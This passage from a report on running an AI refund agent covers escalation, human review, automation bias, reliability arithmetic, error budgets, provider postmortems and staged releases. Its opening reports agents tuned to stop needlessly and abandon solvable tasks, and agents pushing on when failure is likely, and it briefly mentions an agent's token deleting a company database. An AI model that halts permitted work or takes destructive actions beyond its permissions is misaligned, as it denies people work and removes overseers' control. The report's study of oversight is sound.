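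Rewarding agents only for stopping leads them to stop when they could have finished the task. Chen and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the agent framework, including its prompts and stopping rules. When the search rewarded only correct stops, the resulting framework did no better on new impossible retail tasks and solved only 9 of 32 possible ones, down from 19. When the search also rewarded completed work, the resulting framework solved 19. Each task ran only once, but the results show why a shop has to measure needless escalations as well as missed ones.

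Ordinary training may encourage agents to continue even when they are unlikely to succeed. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that if a model is rewarded only for success, even an attempt that will probably fail has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback. They propose training that also rewards the fallback when acting would be unreliable.

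Explaining the costs in the prompt helps only partly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalation. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the cost statement made almost no difference without extended reasoning. Comparing the risk of a wrong answer with the cost of escalation takes one line of arithmetic, so the framework, not the model, should do it and decide whether to escalate.

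### What reviewers miss

Escalation moves the problem to people. Bainbridge argued that automation takes the easy parts of a job and leaves people the parts that designers couldn't automate. An operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which calls for more skill than normal work. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has only been watching doesn't know the current state of the plant well enough to act quickly.

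The first employees to supervise a refund agent will have handled thousands of refunds themselves. Their successors may see only disputes and unusual cases, and never learn what an ordinary refund looks like. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

Watching for rare errors is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

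Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run its commands. At one point, the software replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

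Anthropic published this study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and owners of a live database might be more careful. Still, Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people approve by habit. Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. The 97% figure proves little by itself because most commands are harmless.

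The content of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed decision.

Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers first gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of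 the next 40 wrong, so the figures don't describe ordinary practice.

The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). In 560 assessments of tissue samples, wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgment 38 times, and right advice led them to correct a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

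### When review works

Human review may still be useful despite these results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of 13 studies, but five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. In all four studies without the bias, experts did work that matched their jobs. The radiologists show that expertise alone isn't enough, but a trained refund clerk will probably do better than a paid tester approving commands in someone else's project.

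The design of the human review also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations helped when checking the machine's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they could increase over-reliance.

A refund clerk could therefore read the email, the order and the warehouse's list, and enter an amount before seeing the agent's. The software would then compare the two. For the customer who returned one of two lamps, the clerk would enter €45, and the software would show that this differs from the agent's €90. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it is practical only if the shop escalates a small share of its cases.

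Correcting the agent should also take no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so required extra work. If rejecting a refund means filling in a long form, the shop can expect reviewers to approve more refunds.

A clearer display may not be enough for people to catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not measurably more accurate. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent confidently missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. A useful check tests for a specific way the result could be wrong, for example by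 comparing the number of lamps refunded with the number received.

For longer tasks, people can review the agent's plan instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among several alternatives to approving or rejecting single actions, along with editing an action and flagging actions that can't be undone. It also reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so they may be paying closer attention to fewer events.

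Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period each shift or by practicing on a simulator. Refund clerks could likewise decide 20 ordinary cases a day without the agent's help. This would keep them in practice, and the shop could use their decisions as the random sample for checking whether the agent is getting worse.

Selective automation makes errors easier for reviewers to find, because errors are more common among the escalated cases. In the example, 28% of escalated cases are wrong, compared with 4% of all cases. To estimate how many of these errors reviewers miss, the shop can add some drafts with known errors. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators then stop trusting it. The shop should therefore plant few errors and tell staff about the practice. A small number of planted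 errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 40 of 50, their true miss rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

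## How can an operator know that an agent is reliable enough, and notice when it stops being so?

Staff who check a random sample of refunds may go for weeks without finding a wrong one. How much the shop can conclude from that depends mainly on how many refunds the staff have checked.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose staff check *n* refunds and find no errors. If the agent gets each refund wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n*, or about 3/*n*.

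To show that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong, the shop therefore needs to check about 3,000 refunds and find no errors. That is seven and a half days of traffic at 400 refunds a day, and 150 hours of work at three minutes per check. If staff find one error, they need to check about 4,700 refunds in total to show the same bound, and if they find two, about 6,300.

It is easy to claim too much from this rule:

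- Running 100 test cases 30 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent results, because agents tend to repeat their errors on the same case. For new cases, the bound is closer to 3/100.
- If a tenth of refunds are partial returns, 3,000 refunds contain only 300 of them. The error rate on partial returns could still be 1%.
- If reviewers catch only half of the errors, 3,000 apparently clean refunds show only that fewer than one in 500 is wrong.

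Two papers from 1993 used similar arithmetic to show that testing alone can't establish the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testers with a single copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

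Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing for the same level of reliability takes about 16 days. A refund agent is somewhat like this, because the shop can run thousands of old cases in parallel overnight. But they pointed out that someone has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

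Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program, and has seen it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. When *t* = *t*₀, this is one half. So after 3,000 correct refunds, and with no other evidence, the shop has about an even chance of seeing a wrong one among the next 3,000.

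The shop can accept these limits for wrong amounts, because a refund that is €45 too high is a small loss and 3,000 checks are affordable. But if it will tolerate the agent deleting the order database in at most one case in a million, it needs three million clean cases as evidence, which would take 20 years to collect. For failures this severe, the shop has to rely on restricted permissions and separate backups.

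### Why old evidence loses its value

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a fault in a program may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

A new model is a much bigger change than most repairs because it can alter the agent's response to every email. Adding a sentence to the prompt can do the same. Strictly, the count of refunds handled without error goes back to zero after each change.

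An operator might argue that the next model update will go well because all the earlier ones did. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument, which they apply to development methods. After *n* successes in *n* independent attempts, and with no other knowledge, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine good updates, there would still be a 9% chance that the tenth goes badly. They consider the formula's assumptions probably optimistic, because a new case is rarely as similar to the old ones as the formula requires.

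Models can also change faster than a shop can test them. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the newer model scored higher and hallucinated less, but used 10% to 30% more output tokens. The shop handles 2,800 refunds in seven days, so even if staff had checked every one, they would not have reached 3,000 before OpenAI replaced the model.

Other changes happen without anyone at the shop deciding on them. The descriptions of MCP tools are part of the agent's prompt, so the prompt changes whenever a tool's owner rewords its description. If the payment provider switches its amounts from euros to cents, a request to refund 45 will refund 45 cents, which is still a valid amount.

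The error rate can also rise because customers make different requests, even if the agent is as good as before. Suppose the agent gets 1% of partial returns wrong and handles all other refunds correctly. If partial returns rise from 10% to 30% of refunds after Christmas, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

### Objectives and error budgets

An operator needs a target to compare these rates with. Site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running large online services, uses a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for how often a service must behave correctly over a stated period. The failures that the target permits are called the error budget. If the objective is that 99.9% of 12,000 monthly refunds are correct, the error budget is 12 incorrect refunds a month.

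The budget helps settle arguments about whether to release a change. The team can try a new model or prompt while much of the budget is left. Once it is used up, the team stops making risky changes and works on reliability.

The shop might set two objectives for a 30-day month:

| | Wrong payments | Slow replies |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 99.9% of refunds are right | 99% of customers get a reply within ten minutes |
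| Error budget for 12,000 refunds | 12 | 120 |
| How the shop counts them | payments compared with the warehouse's records, plus audits | time stamps |
| What happens when the budget is gone | the agent only drafts refunds, and staff release them | the team postpones new features and works on speed |

The shop should have separate budgets for wrong payments and late replies. With a single budget of 132 bad events, it could send 132 wrong payments, answer every email promptly and still meet its objective. Separate budgets also let the shop accept more of one failure to reduce the other. For example, adding a check that delays some replies by a minute may be worthwhile if it prevents a few wrong payments.

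Uptime, the share of time that a service responds, can be higher in a month when the shop suffers more harm. A one-hour outage lowers the month's uptime to 99.86% and delays about 17 refunds. If the agent instead overpays 2% of the month's refunds by €45, the shop loses €10,800, yet uptime can be 100%. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about air traffic control, where certain kinds of incorrect output are probably more dangerous than an occasional long outage.

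A provider's availability figure is even less informative. OpenAI's status notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) states that the company reports availability in aggregate across all customer tiers, models and error types. In its first minutes, the notice did not specify whether the model's answers had become worse or only slower.

Counting wrong payments takes more work than measuring uptime. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) argues that a good final answer doesn't prove that the workflow was correct, and recommends checking the outcome against authoritative records. For the shop, these are the payment provider's list of payments and the warehouse's list of returned items. Software can compare them for every refund, but it will miss errors that neither list shows, such as a refund for a lamp the customer broke.

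Audits can find some of those errors, but slowly. If staff check 20 random refunds a day and find nothing wrong in a month, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. The agent could still have made 60 wrong payments, five times the budget. Audits are better at revealing a sudden drop in reliability. If the error rate jumps to 2%, staff have a 94% chance of finding at least one error within a week.

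*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

### When quality falls but the service stays up

The best documented case of this kind began on August 5, 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, which occurred while the models themselves stayed the same.

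The August 5 bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts, which made the answers worse. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Customers who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, so some were affected far more than these averages suggest.

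The other two bugs arrived in late August. One occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai characters appeared in English answers or code contained obvious mistakes. The other was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. It sometimes excluded the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

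Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and tries changes on a small group of users before a wider release. These precautions missed the bugs, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Customers complained, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's status notice on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records it as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug.

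The misrouting rate differed for customers who used the same model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. To identify what it has tested, a company therefore needs to record the provider and the route to the model as well as the model's name.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the causes were three changes to products built around the model:

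- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. It reversed this deliberate trade-off on April 7, after users complained.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent continued without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions.
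- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use. The third had passed weeks of internal testing. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected, so a company with its own agent framework would not have noticed a problem.

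A small drop in an agent's success rate is hard to detect with a small test suite. If the rate falls from 90% to 87%, a company needs about 1,800 independent runs of each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from luck. With 100 or 200 runs, it would usually conclude that nothing had changed.

In a less clear-cut case at OpenAI, users complained that the coding agent Codex was getting worse, although the company's main product metrics showed no sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team investigated for a week and found no single large cause. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

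People had also changed how they used Codex. They connected more MCP tools, and a growing share of sessions ran long enough for the framework to replace the conversation with a summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell each time this happened. Some of the decline was therefore probably due to a shift in inputs, and would have occurred even with a stable model and a perfect server.

### Controlling and detecting change

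A company can at least choose when it changes models. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026) recommends version pinning, which means requesting a dated version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, instead of "chat-latest", the name for whatever model OpenAI currently considers the latest. The shop should also keep its prompt, framework version and reasoning effort fixed, and record them with every refund.

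Pinning the model version would not have prevented the bugs of August 2025, because the model was the same throughout. Providers also eventually withdraw old versions. So the shop needs ways to test its own changes and detect changes made by others.

**Repeated tests.** Every day, the shop can run a fixed set of test cases through the provider and settings it uses for customers' cases. There is some evidence that this helps. OpenAI found the weaker hardware partly by testing each type separately, and then removed it. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic announced that it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. But a fixed set gradually becomes less like the real cases, so the shop should keep adding recent refunds.

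**Logs of behavior.** Logs can show that an agent's behavior has changed before anyone knows whether its answers are worse. During the decline of spring 2026, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm everything in this analysis, but the symptoms match closely. The shop could track how often its agent reads the warehouse's list before proposing a payment. A fall from 98% to 80% would justify an investigation even if no customer had complained.

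In a **shadow run**, a new version receives copies of real cases and proposes payments, but the framework doesn't carry them out. If the old and new versions agree on 1,960 of 2,000 refunds, staff only have to review the 40 disagreements to find out which version is better. This review won't catch errors that both versions make. A shadow run also can't show how a customer would have replied to the new version's questions.

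**Staged release.** The shop can give the new version 5% of refunds, which is 20 a day, and have staff check all of them. If the new version gets 2% of refunds wrong, staff have a 95% chance of finding an error within seven and a half days, during which it will make about three wrong payments. If the shop instead released it to everyone and checked 20 random refunds a day, finding an error would take just as long, but the new version would make about 60 wrong payments in that time.

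A small first stage can still miss a fault that affects few requests, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Anthropic has since promised longer waiting periods and more gradual releases for changes that could reduce quality, but it has not published measurements of how much they help. The argument for shadow runs and audits also relies mostly on calculations like those above.

**Sampled audits.** Staff learn more from 20 checks a day if they include more of the riskier cases than a random sample would. If a tenth of refunds are for partial returns, a random sample contains about two of them. Checking ten partial returns and ten other refunds gives five times as much evidence about this riskier group. To estimate the overall error rate, the shop then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all refunds.

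Audits are especially important for overpayments, because a customer who gets €90 instead of €45 has much less reason to complain. The public complaints that prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate came from people who were worse off because of the fault.

**Incident review.** When staff discover a wrong payment, they should find out why each check let it through, search past payments for the same error and add the case to the test suite. After Thai characters appeared in its model's output, Anthropic similarly added a test for unexpected characters. In its 2026 investigation, it also gave the faulty code change to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not find it.

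Reviews produce diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

### Who lets automated checks decide?

Some companies let agents change code or systems in production without human review if the change passes automated tests. When VentureBeat surveyed its readers in 2026, 75% in July and 56% in August said their companies allowed such changes or were preparing to allow them within a year (Plumb, 2026).

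The August figure combines the 32% of companies that already allowed some low-risk changes with the 24% that were working toward allowing them. It excludes companies without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118 of the 140 respondents. Over the same month, the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

A fall of 19 points in a month is surprisingly large. The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53% against 44%), but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share within that group dropped from 88% to 61%. Even if the August sample had been random, the figure would have a margin of error of about nine points. An earlier wave described by Machine Learning Times put the share at two thirds, though possibly on a different basis. The surveys are reasonable evidence that companies disagree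 about removing human approval, but weaker evidence of a trend.

In another August result, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release reported at least one case in the past year where an agent or LLM feature passed and then failed customers. A company with 100 successful releases and one bad one would count, so the figure is not a failure rate. It does show that passing an internal test is often not enough to establish that an agent is reliable.

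### Measured rates or a structured argument?

An operator could support the claim that the refund agent is reliable with a single number, such as no errors in 3,000 audited refunds, or with an assurance case. An assurance case is a written argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The National Academies recommended making explicit dependability claims for software, separating the crucial properties from the desirable ones, and prominently stating the assumptions about the environment.

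Part of the shop's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Still valid after a change of model? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than €5,000 an hour | tests of the limit in the refund service | yes |
| The agent has no other way to make payments | a search for stored credentials, and attempted payments that fail | yes, if its tools and permissions stay the same |
| At most one refund in 1,000 is wrong | 3,000 audited refunds without an error | no |
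| Staff will notice a jump in errors within a week | the audit calculation, and planted errors | partly, since new errors may be harder to recognize |

The measured rate is better evidence about ordinary refunds, because it includes mistakes that nobody anticipated, but it can't establish that very rare disasters are rare enough. The first two claims limit the loss even if the model behaves far worse than it ever has. They also still hold when the shop changes models, so it doesn't have to rebuild all its evidence.

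An assurance case can be persuasive and still be wrong. The shop may overlook a danger or accept an assumption without testing it. PocketOS's founder believed that the token used to delete the database could only manage web domains. Writing that belief down as a claim would have helped only if someone had then tested what the token could do.

Combining different kinds of evidence is also difficult. Littlewood and Strigini criticize informal ways of doing this, and calculate that even rigorously combining a good development record with a long test without failures adds only modest confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim, and that expert judgment will probably remain part of the argument for such claims.

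Doubt about a claimed error rate can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose the refunds manager is 95% sure that at most 0.1% of refunds are wrong, but thinks the rate could be as high as 5% if that is wrong. The manager should plan for an average error rate of up to about 0.35% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%). Halving the claimed rate would lower this only to 0.30%, while halving the doubt would lower it to 0.22%. In this example, the manager gains more from testing the assumptions behind the claim than from claiming a lower rate.
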